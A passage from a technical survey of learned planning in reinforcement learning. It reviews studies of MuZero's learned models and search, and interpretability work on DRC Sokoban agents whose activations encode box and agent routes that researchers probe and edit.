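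For a policy that always chooses a, the update in the real environment is 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 5.5. In the learned model it is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The model and the environment are value equivalent for this policy and this v, although the model never predicts the right next state. For a policy that always chooses b, the real update is 0 and the model's is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A search using the model would therefore prefer b, which is the worse action. The equivalence for action a also depends on v. If v gave Z a value of 8, the model's update for a would rise to 8.2 while the real one stayed at 5.5.

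Adding policies and functions to the two sets leaves fewer models that qualify. With 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 180 free parameters. Grimm and colleagues prove that matching the updates for two independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 100 of these free. With ten independent functions, none remain free, and only the true transition probabilities qualify. A model can therefore differ from the world because it has to be right for only a limited range of policies and values.

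That freedom is useful if the model is too small to represent everything. When Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models on a few simple tasks, training for value equivalence usually led to better policies than training to predict the next state. They treat MuZero as a loose instance of their principle, with sequences of actions sampled from MuZero's own play in place of policies. If MuZero's games contained action a but almost never b, its training would do little to correct the model's mistake about b.

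The loss may not find an equivalent model even where one exists. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that MuZero-family losses, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and they propose corrections. They also find that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values accurately (as the model that always predicts Z does for action a), but that learning random transitions still has advantages. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for provable guarantees for MuZero-style learning in a much simpler setting, controlling noisy linear systems with quadratic costs.

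### Familiar and unfamiliar play

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far trained models are from value equivalence. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They defined the model's error on a sequence of actions as the difference between the total discounted reward in the real environment and the total the model predicted. This tests the model's own predictions without using the value network.

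The first test evaluated each model on action sequences from the behaviour policy, the search-based policy that generated MuZero's training data. The longest sequences matched the number of steps the model was unrolled in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. Errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew with length, so the models were not fully value equivalent even on familiar play and within the sequence lengths used in training.

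The next experiment tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 of them) and of four actions in the other two games. In all three games and throughout training, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to choose. However, most of the unlikely sequences are bad play, and a planner doesn't need accurate values for them as long as it avoids them.

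The model's accuracy matters more for good play that the agent has not yet learned, because a search can hardly discover a better way to play if the model does not predict that it is better. He and colleagues therefore used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

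Finally, they tested how well the models support planning. They replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model, so the search depended on the model alone. They also ran a "free search", which gives every action the same prior, and repeated both searches in the real environment for comparison.

| | Free search in the learned model | Search guided by the learned prior |
|---|---|---|
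| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, but far worse than in the real environment | Better than the policy network alone |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the policy network alone |

In AlphaZero, the prior mainly saves time by directing the search to promising moves. He et al. conclude that in MuZero it also keeps the search where the model is accurate, because the prior favours actions the agent has often taken. They checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. When the prior guided the search, it visited more familiar actions, and the model's errors along the action sequences it tried were smaller. In the example above, a very low prior for action b could stop the search from ever visiting it and finding the model's false value of 9.

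These planning tests are harsher than MuZero's normal use. In Lunar Lander, the search could look up to 128 steps ahead in models that had unrolled only ten steps in training. The random playouts also often take unlikely actions, for which the models are least accurate. With its usual search, which includes the value network, MuZero clearly outperformed its policy network throughout training in all three games. The results in Go also show that a guided search can make good use of a learned model even when it runs for far longer than in training. He and colleagues argue convincingly that the model is unreliable for unfamiliar play. They suggest more tentatively that the model's main benefit may be to give the network a better representation of policies and values.

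### What the imagined states contain

A model could predict rewards well while representing the game in a strange way. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined the hidden states in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The true state is two numbers, the car's position and velocity, while the hidden state had four or eight in the agents they plotted. The encoded states reproduced much of the true state space, although the training did not require this. The network had also stretched and bent that space so that states lay close together if the car could get quickly from one to the other.

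de Vries and colleagues then followed a successful run in two ways. They encoded every real observation with h, and they also encoded only the first one and applied g repeatedly with the actions of the run. The two paths should describe the same journey, but the imagined one went to a completely different region of the hidden space. This happened again and again across their experiments.

The separation doesn't necessarily harm the predictions, because f can learn to make them from both regions. But h and g then have to learn separately about the same situations, so de Vries and colleagues expected the model to generalise less well. They tried two extra loss terms. One pulls the imagined states towards the encoded ones, and the other requires a decoder to recover the real observation from each imagined state. Both brought the paths closer together and sped up learning in MountainCar, where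 rewards are rare, but neither helped in Cart Pole.

The ordinary model was useful over longer periods than its training covered. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" the agents by showing them the real state only at intervals and letting the model fill the gaps. All the agents still solved MountainCar when they saw every tenth state, although training had unrolled the model for only three steps. One agent trained with the term that pulls the paths together succeeded with gaps of up to 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode. These results come from a single run of each agent on a very simple task.

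In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) extended this work to games with many more possible states. They trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into boards or screen images. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were still accurate after a few imagined moves. By 20 moves they were blurred but still broadly followed the real game. The Atari images deteriorated sooner, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder often failed to show the ball even when h had just encoded the real screen.

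Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, which favors hidden states that contain what the decoder needs. The probes in the Leela studies, by contrast, read a finished network. For the Atari games, they also added a loss term that aligns imagined and encoded states, and in Breakout the decoded images were much less clear without it. The images therefore show what a MuZero model can represent when trained this way, and an ordinary one may retain less. Adding the decoder changed playing strength only moderately, with no consistent direction across the five games.

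In one Gomoku search, MuZero's tree included positions that the rules forbid, with a stone placed on an occupied point and moves made after Black had already won. The boards decoded from these positions were blurred. In one of them, White completed five in a row after Black's win, but the predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

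Guei and colleagues also examined why MuZero plays well even though its model becomes less accurate with each imagined step. MCTS relies on average values, and in Go, averaging the predicted values over 15 or 30 imagined steps gave a much smaller error than using a single step, probably because predictions that were too high offset others that were too low. Averaging made no difference in Pong, so the model's errors there seem to be consistently in one direction. Such errors do little harm if they are similar for every action, because the search only has to rank the actions.

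The averaging argument has limits. Guei and colleagues show that the search would still settle on the best action if the average error for each action shrank to zero, but they assume that it does, based on measurements along the moves of recorded games. He and colleagues found that errors are larger for unfamiliar actions, and visiting such an action more often may not cancel them. When Guei and colleagues increased the number of simulations, play improved in Go and Gomoku, stayed the same in Pong, and got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after several thousand simulations.

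### Search in training and search in play

MuZero uses its search to produce training targets and to choose actions, both during training and when it plays afterward. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these uses in eight environments. The table shows the scores of agents that play without search after different kinds of training. A score of 0 corresponds to an untrained network, and 100 to the full MuZero, which also searches when it plays. Agents that did not use the full search for their training targets used a search that looks only one action ahead.

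| Environment | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (making a simulated animal run) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (making a simulated body stand) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a simplified version) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
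| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

An agent with only the one-step targets, and no search for choosing actions, had a median score of 46.7. Using the full search in training raised this to 90.3, and searching in play added the last 9.7 points. In most of these environments, search therefore helps more by improving training than by choosing the final action. Acrobot and Go are the clear exceptions. Without search in play, the Go agent's win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%, while the share of Sokoban puzzles solved fell only from 97% to 85%.

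In the Sokoban row, MuZero learned nothing useful when its targets came from a one-step look-ahead. Targets from a deep search were necessary for this version of MuZero, but not for learning Sokoban in general, since the recurrent agent in the other Sokoban studies learned the puzzle from rewards alone.

Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training and still obtained reasonable policies, even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees were better in both. This matters for any attempt to infer look-ahead from training on search results, because a network can learn to play reasonably well from searches that looked only a short way ahead.

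Replacing the learned model with the real environment during play also improved scores only slightly, by a median of about 2 percentage points across environments. Breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn and ignores the prior, made play much worse even in the real environment, where the transitions are always correct. The remaining source of error was the value network, which Hamrick and colleagues think is least reliable after actions that the policy would seldom choose. The prior therefore protects the search from errors in the value network as well as errors in the model, which He and colleagues isolated by removing the value network.

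The policy network plays well without search in six of the eight environments. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw the same in the Atari games and suggested that the policy had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training. But a network can learn to choose good actions without learning to search.

When MuZero plays without search, it uses only h and f. The dynamics function, which contains the transition model, does not run, so good play in this condition can't come from the network trying out actions in its learned model. Any look-ahead must take place inside h and f, as it would inside the layers of Leela's network.

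Training pushes h to encode information about the future. The network has to predict, from s₀ and a sequence of actions, what a search will recommend up to five steps later, so s₀ must contain the information those predictions need. But the actions come from recorded games in training and from the search in play, so s₀ can contain information about what would follow from a given action without containing a plan for the agent's own actions.

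These studies show that a network can learn a model good enough for planning without being trained to reproduce its environment, at least for play similar to what it has already experienced. They do not show that the network searches by itself, because hand-written code proposes the alternatives and compares them. Tests like those of Jenner and colleagues could check whether the output of h contains later actions and whether the first move depends on them, but the studies of MuZero examined its model and its search instead.

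## A Sokoban agent that forms plans without being given any search

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to play the puzzle game Sokoban. Unlike Leela's network and MuZero's, the agent had no search to imitate. It learned from reward alone, and it behaved much as a planning program would. Two other groups later trained agents of the same design and examined their activations. Both found plans that the agents follow, but they disagree about whether the agents find those plans by searching.

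### Sokoban and its irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, an agent moves one square at a time around a small walled grid and has to push boxes onto targets, four of each in these studies. When the agent steps into a square that holds a box, the box slides one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes, and it would have to stand inside a wall to push one out of a corner, so a box in a corner stays there forever.

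Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a target lies at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, with a box right beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a reward at once, but it also blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the box inside and the level can no longer be solved. To solve it, the agent must first push the near box out of the way.

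Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. The levels in these studies measure only 8 × 8 squares inside the outer wall. Guez and colleagues released 900,000 levels for training, along with medium and hard sets selected by whether an agent could solve each level. They tested on levels outside the training set, so an agent could not succeed by memorising solutions.

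### Three layers, run three times

Guez and colleagues named their network DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a standard recurrent layer, which carries a memory from one step to the next and learns what to keep in it. In a ConvLSTM, the memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer of the agents in the later studies holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them from the square itself and its eight neighbours. The version that most of this work examines, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs all three of them three times before each action. One run through the layers is a tick. If i stands for the encoded picture of the board and s for the memory of all three layers, one step of the game computes

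s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t))

where f is a single tick. A small output network then turns the result into a probability for each action and a predicted value.

This gives nine sequential layers of computation per action, and because s(t) passes to the next step, the agent can continue a calculation where it left off. Guez and colleagues also fed each layer a summary of the whole board, because information would otherwise spread only between neighbouring squares, and they connected the top layer back to the bottom layer. These additions improved performance slightly. Nothing in the design resembles a tree of positions or a simulator of the game.

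The training signal contains much less information than Leela's. For every action a that the agent took, training moves the parameters in the direction

(g − v) · ∇ ln π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network gave the action, g is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, v is the network's prediction of that sum, and ∇ ln π(a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. If the network predicted 6, the action becomes more likely when the rest of the episode brings 10 and less likely when it brings only 3. The Sokoban agent receives a single number for the action it took and never an example of a better one, whereas visit counts compare all the legal moves.

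### What the agent's behaviour suggests

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects. They argued that a definition based on the agent's inner workings might exclude even a network that reproduced a planner's decisions almost perfectly. They proposed that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute.

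After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels from the unfiltered set. A large ResNet, a deep convolutional network with no memory from one step to the next, solved 96%, so it failed four times as often. Three networks whose structure imitates a planning method solved between 56% and 84%. The gap between DRC(3,3) and the ResNet was wider early in training. After 20 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 80% of the levels and the ResNet solved 14%.

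The agent also generalised well. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 levels, it scored 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. An agent trained only on levels with four boxes lost 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven, compared with 34% for an earlier system built to plan with a learned model. Hand-written search still did better on the hard levels. A larger DRC network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% but took ten hours.

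To test whether the agent could use extra time, Guez and colleagues made it do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of an episode. These thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved by about 5%, but they did not help a simpler LSTM whose memory was not laid out like the board. Later papers give different numbers of steps for this gain, though the difference does not affect the conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a gain of 4.7% for a network that receives the first observation ten times, which fits the original experiment. The comparisons in an earlier study by the same group use six thinking steps.

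This behaviour suggests that the agent plans, but doesn't establish it. The extra ticks might let the network extract more complicated features of the position, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The ResNet also solved 96% of these levels, so most of them don't require memory. Guez and colleagues had no evidence from inside the network, and Bush and colleagues set out to find some.

### A map of future pushes

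Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that an agent with a memory laid out like the board would plan square by square, and looked for two pieces of information at each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again before the episode ends and, if so, from which direction
- whether a box will leave the square and, if so, in which direction the agent will push it

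Each has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". The right answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode ended. The labels change as the agent moves, because they refer to the next visit or push.

The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. The researchers therefore scored the probes by F1, averaged equally over the five answers. In the second layer, probes that read a single square's memory scored about 93 out of 100 for the boxes and 86 for the agent's path. The same probes on the raw input scored 25 and 23. When the probes could also read the eight neighbouring squares, the score for boxes rose only to 95, while the raw-input score doubled to 52. The network therefore stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

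If the answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly join into routes from boxes to targets. The agent's plan is more like a map than a list of instructions. Bush and colleagues also looked for a list, using probes that read a layer's whole memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the small ones but did only slightly better than probes on the raw input. The map gives the order of pushes along each route but does not directly give the order in which the agent will move the boxes.

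The arrows for the agent's own steps contain many more mistakes than those for the boxes, usually where the agent is walking without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect the agent first plans routes for the boxes and then adds its own path where needed. This would make sense, since most of the difficulty in Sokoban is deciding where the boxes go.

### Watching a route form

The network computes in ticks, so the researchers could decode the map after each one. Some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, until the two parts meet. Several routes can grow in the same tick.

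The decoded routes also change when they would not work. In one level, the arrows first lead a box along a short route, down through a corridor to the nearest target. This route is impossible because the box would block the agent's way to the side it has to push from next. Over the following ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces it. In another level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One of these boxes can reach no other target, and by the fifth tick the arrows lead the other box elsewhere.

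Bush and colleagues changed some levels while the agent was playing. When they placed a wall across a planned route, the route on the map changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent switched to the shorter route in some levels and kept the old one in others. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and does no further work on them. In levels with no agent on the board, routes between boxes and targets still formed, though some later disappeared.

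The researchers built the levels in all these examples by hand and chose which examples to show, so the examples are good evidence that the network can revise a route, but not of how often it does. For a broader measurement, they made the agent stand still for five thinking steps (15 ticks) in 1,000 episodes and compared the map after each tick with what the agent and the boxes later did. The map became more accurate over the 15 ticks in all three layers, even though the input stayed the same.

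They also tested blocked corridors of different lengths, like the one described earlier. If the agent works backward from the far end, it should need more thinking steps for longer corridors. It solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed two steps to do so at length 10 and three at length 14. The decoded maps are consistent with this explanation. At first the agent's path leads straight into the near box, which would push that box onto the target. The path to the far box then grows backward along the corridor, and when it reaches the entrance, the first push changes.

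A simple heuristic that responds to the near box and target would not depend on the corridor's length in this way. However, almost any calculation that uses information from the far end would take longer in a longer corridor, because the layers pass detailed information only between neighbouring squares. The result supports the view that the network calculates consequences step by step, but the network could produce it without comparing complete plans.

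### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on the map by building levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in others they were for one box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and the vector for a suitable direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had used it. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

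The table shows the success rates in per cent over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes. For comparison, the researchers added vectors of similar size from probes with random parameters.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's path, trained probes | Box's path, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
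| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors work surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's path vary widely between probes, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points in layer 3. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance on the short route can keep the agent off it. The results for boxes in layer 3 are the most convincing because random vectors almost never produce them. The edit also marks a direction on only one square of the long route, and the decoded maps show the agent filling in the rest.

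An edit can even substitute for thinking time. Bush and colleagues made 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent must not block. It solved none of them without thinking steps and the great majority with them. Without giving it these steps, the researchers then added the vector for stepping into the corridor to the network's representation of the entrance, as if the backward path had already arrived there. This let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, and so could adding the vector for pushing the near box aside. The entrance edit worked well in layer 2, where the box edit did no better than random vectors, but the box edit was much more successful than the entrance edit in layer 3. Bush and colleagues think this suggests that the network detects conflicts between routes at around layer 2 and changes the boxes' routes in layer 3.

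With these edits, researchers can write a different plan into the Sokoban agent's activations and predict which route it will take. No edit in the work on Leela gave this much control, and subtracting a probe's direction there damaged play about as much as a random change did.

### Pushes predicted fifty steps ahead

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a different agent. They trained a DRC(3,3) for two billion steps, following the original training closely, and it solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium ones. Their probes could predict box movements about 50 steps ahead in episodes that last at most 120 steps. As in Bush and colleagues' agent, the plan grew longer and more accurate over the first few steps.

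Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in one respect than Bush and colleagues, who had designed levels with two clear routes. They tested their edits on positions from ordinary play and tried to make the agent immediately take a different action. Averaged over the alternative actions, edits to the box representation succeeded 49.3% of the time and edits to the representation of the agent's own path 7.1%. The rates rise to 82.5% and 20.7% if a position counts as a success whenever at least one alternative action worked.

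The low figures for the agent's path are compatible with the 98.8% in the table above because the positions were different. The path representation matters mainly when the agent is walking without a box, and the levels of Bush and colleagues gave it a choice in that situation. In ordinary play, the agent is often pushing a box, and the box's route then determines its next step. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same division in simple levels of their own. When the agent had two equally good ways to walk to a box, editing the path representation determined which one it took. When a box could go several ways, editing the box representation worked better.

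In one nearly empty level, the researchers steered a box for four steps along a route they had chosen. When they stopped editing the agent's memory, the agent switched to a shorter route. The agent therefore keeps recomputing its plan from the board as it goes, rather than just carrying out whatever plan is in its memory.

### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent often walks in circles before it starts to push boxes. They call this pacing and proposed that it gives the network more ticks to work on its plan. Pacing looks like a mistake because it loses points and doesn't move any boxes.

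If the agent moves in cycles to gain time for planning, it should cycle less when given time to think without moving. Adding thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that normally occur in the first five steps. The researchers then replaced each of 13,702 cycles from throughout the medium levels with the same number of thinking steps. In 82% of cases, the agent did not begin another cycle for at least as many steps as the original had lasted. The plan also improved faster during cycles. The F1 score of the box probe rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 at similar times in levels without a cycle.

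These results show that standing still can replace most pacing, and that the plan improves in the meantime. They are weaker evidence that the agent paces in order to think. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31, against 13 for always answering yes, so the network does not seem to track whether the agent is in one. Some cycles may come from indecision. In the level with two equally good paths, the agent walked three steps right, came back, and went left. Thinking steps would also remove this kind of cycle, because the plan would settle before the agent moved.

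Extra time seems to help mainly by making the agent less greedy. In levels that it failed without thinking steps but solved with six, the agent took much longer to place the first three boxes, while the time for the fourth hardly changed. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps starts with a convenient box and later cuts another off from its target. With thinking steps, it places the boxes in an order that leaves room for all of them. More time does not always help. In a set of puzzles made for people, the agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, while another level needed 128.

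### Search or something simpler

Bush and colleagues describe the agent's method as a parallel form of bidirectional search. Searching from both ends can save a lot of computation because the two searches only have to meet in the middle. This suits Sokoban, where boxes and targets are obvious starting points, whereas MCTS works only forward. Bush and colleagues think the agent was able to adapt its method to the puzzle because it learned the method instead of being given a general-purpose one. They mention that one of the strongest Sokoban programs without deep learning also searches from both ends.

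Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs of explicit search in their agent and found none. Comparing plans requires some measure of how good each one is, so they trained probes to read the predicted value. Probes on a layer's whole memory explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the value's variation, which is unsurprising because the network has to output that value anyway. Probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers saw no sign in their readings of separate values for different plans. A probe on the average of all squares did nearly as well as one on the whole memory. The researchers think such probes probably count the squares the agent is going to step on, because every step carries a penalty and the length of the solution almost determines the value. In that case, the value belongs to the one plan in the agent's memory, and the network may never score an alternative.

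They also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm that always expands the position with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. They estimated the remaining steps by adding up the distances from each box to its nearest target. If the agent searched in the same way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions. The trend in that direction was weak, and they leaned, with low confidence, towards the view that the agent does not use explicit search.

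The comparison with A* provides little evidence about the kind of search Bush and colleagues propose. A* works forward, examining whole arrangements of the board one at a time, while the DRC network can extend many routes at once from both ends, so a level could be hard for one method and easy for the other. The missing plan values are a more serious problem for the claim that the network searches, although a network could reject an impossible route without giving it a numerical value.

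The routes that grow in parallel in Bush and colleagues' examples mostly belong to different boxes, so they are parts of one plan rather than competing plans. When a route turns out to be impossible, another replaces it. That is enough to justify their claim that the agent plans, but internal search would require it to choose between several plans. The levels with a removed wall are some evidence against such a choice, because an agent that kept comparing routes by length should have adopted every new shortcut. Taufeeque and colleagues also describe a level in which their agent tries endlessly to put two boxes on the same target, the kind of conflict that Bush and colleagues' agent resolved in its first few ticks.

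Neither group's probes could show how the network extends a route or why it drops one. By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues had examined the weights that extend and drop routes, and they too now describe the network's method as bidirectional search.

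## How the Sokoban network builds, prunes and chooses a plan

A probe can read routes from the Sokoban network's activations, but the rules for constructing those routes are in the network's weights. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out many of these rules for the DRC(3,3) agent from their group's 2024 study. They revised the paper for a 2026 conference under the title *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Both versions compare the network's method with bidirectional search.

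Suppose every position allows four moves and the solution takes ten. A forward search may have to try 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million, while a textbook bidirectional search, with five moves from each end, tries about 2,000. The program needs a transition model to generate the positions next to each one it has reached. It also records how it reached each position and in how many moves, so that it can reconstruct the route at the end and verify that no shorter one exists.

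### Path channels

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, and researchers can draw it as a picture. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and labelled 75 of them, including 59 "path channels" that hold parts of the plan. In a box-right channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it right.

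Labels based on looking at pictures can be wrong, so the researchers checked how well they could reconstruct each channel from simple facts about the level. For the box-movement channels, reconstructions that used only the present board, such as the positions of boxes and targets, had an average correlation of 21% with the actual channels. Adding the later moves of the agent and boxes raised this to 66%, so these channels contain a good deal of information about the future that is not obvious from the board.

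The network can store two plans for the same square separately because some path channels cover about the next ten steps and others cover later ones. Suppose the agent must push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. A long-term channel stores the downward push, while the planned push to the right keeps the short-term down channel inactive. Once the agent has pushed the first box off the square, this suppression ends and the downward push moves into the short-term channel.

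Other channels turn the plan into an action. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the network copies each planned downward push to an agent-down channel, one square higher. The agent-movement channels also mark the agent's path to the box. Four more channels pick out the next move at the agent's square, and another four spread it over the whole board, where the output network reads it.

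Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by editing channels in 10,000 positions to make the agent take a different action. The table gives the size of each group and the percentage of positions in which the edit worked. The last two rows give results from the team's 2024 probes.

| Edited group | Channels | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the board | 4 | 99.7 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9 |
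| Box and agent movement together | 30 | 88.1 |
| Box movement | 20 | 86.3 |
| Agent movement | 10 | 53.2 |
| Probe for box movement | – | 82.5 |
| Probe for agent movement | – | 20.7 |

All these figures use the more generous measure from 2024, which needs only one alternative action to work. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the agent often doesn't follow edits that would get a box stuck. The channels clearly improve on the probe for the agent's movement. For box movement, the difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the two figures, so the main gain is knowing which channels the probe was reading. The agent-movement score is low partly because, as in 2024, the test included positions where the agent was pushing a box.

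The researchers also tested where the network keeps the plan between steps. For a chosen group of channels, they replaced the stored activations with what the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still take part in the current calculation but could not carry over anything older. On medium levels, replacing the activations of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Replacing those of the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random. The network therefore stores the plan mostly in the path channels, though the 10.5% drop suggests that the other channels also carry something useful.

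### Starting and extending a path

A path begins with the encoder, the part of the network that processes the picture of the board. The encoder has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could combine its weights with those of the next layer into a single 9 × 9 kernel for each channel. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. The kernels for the box-right channels activate squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. These squares mark the start of a route from the box and the end of a route to the target.

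Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen these pieces. Let R(x, y) be the activation of the box-right channel at column x and row y, with rows counted from the top, and let D be the same for the box-down channel. Without the network's gates and the differences between its layers, the update of the box-right channel looks roughly like this:

new R(x, y) = a · [R(x−1, y) + R(x+1, y)] + b · [D(x, y−1) + D(x+1, y)] − stop(x, y)

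R(x−1, y) extends a path forward, because a box pushed right from the square on the left arrives at (x, y) and can continue right. R(x+1, y) extends a path backward, because a box that leaves the next square to the right must first have reached it, possibly from (x, y). The two D terms do the same for paths that turn, and the box-up channel contributes similarly. The weight a is larger than b, so a path normally turns only when it can't continue straight.

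Without the stop term, these sums would extend a path into a wall or past a target. Negative contributions at walls, at targets and next to boxes cancel this extension. A similar mechanism removes moves from the plan after the agent has made them. Kernels that detect the new positions of the agent and the box add activation of the opposite sign there.

The extension kernels serve as part of a transition model, since they encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it, and the stop signals encode some of what can block it. In the conference version, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore write of "part of a learned transition model", whereas the title of the first version referred to a transition model without qualification. A textbook Sokoban search would generate the whole board after each push. The network has no such unified state and treats each box separately. This saves much computation,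 because the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of boxes, but other mechanisms must then resolve conflicts between boxes.

Each 3 × 3 kernel can extend a path by only one square, so the network has to apply its kernels repeatedly. On a 20 × 20 board, the paths reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. A network with fewer layers should therefore start with a less complete plan and catch up over later steps. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, observed this in related Sokoban agents that run through their layers only once per step. They read each agent's planned moves with a probe, set so that about 93% of its predictions were right. At first, the probe found more of the later moves in a four-layer agent than in a two-layer one, but the two-layer agent caught up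 within a few steps, and both performed almost equally well. This fits a plan that grows with repeated computation, although the study did not examine the kernels.

### Two equally good routes

The extension kernels often draw more than one route for the same box. In the main example of Taufeeque and colleagues, the target is below and to the right of a box, so the agent can choose between two equally long routes: down and then right, or right and then down. The example covers the first three steps of the level, with three ticks per action.

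By the second tick, both routes are visible on the map of path channels. The encoder kernels have drawn segments forward from the box and backward from the target, and the down and right channels are about equally active on the box's square. The extension kernels then lengthen the segments, first in straight lines and then around corners. At the sixth tick, just before the agent's second action, the down channel becomes more active than the right channel on the box's square. Extension continues until the eighth tick, while the route that starts with a push to the right fades.

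Taufeeque and colleagues call the mechanism behind this choice winner-takes-all. On each square, the short-term box channels for different directions subtract from one another, and a steep S-shaped function, the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), exaggerates the difference. A toy version with two directions shows how this can break an exact tie. Let d and r be the down and right activations on the box's square, and update both repeatedly by

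d ← σ(8 · (1.1d − r))

r ← σ(8 · (r − d))

The factor 1.1 slightly favors down over right, as the real network's weights do. If both start at 0.50, down rises to 0.60, 0.78 and then 0.99 over three updates, while right stays at 0.50 and then falls to 0.31 and 0.02. Without the subtractions, both would rise to about 0.98 in the first update and stay high. Similarly, when the researchers set the kernels between the real network's box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes remained active.

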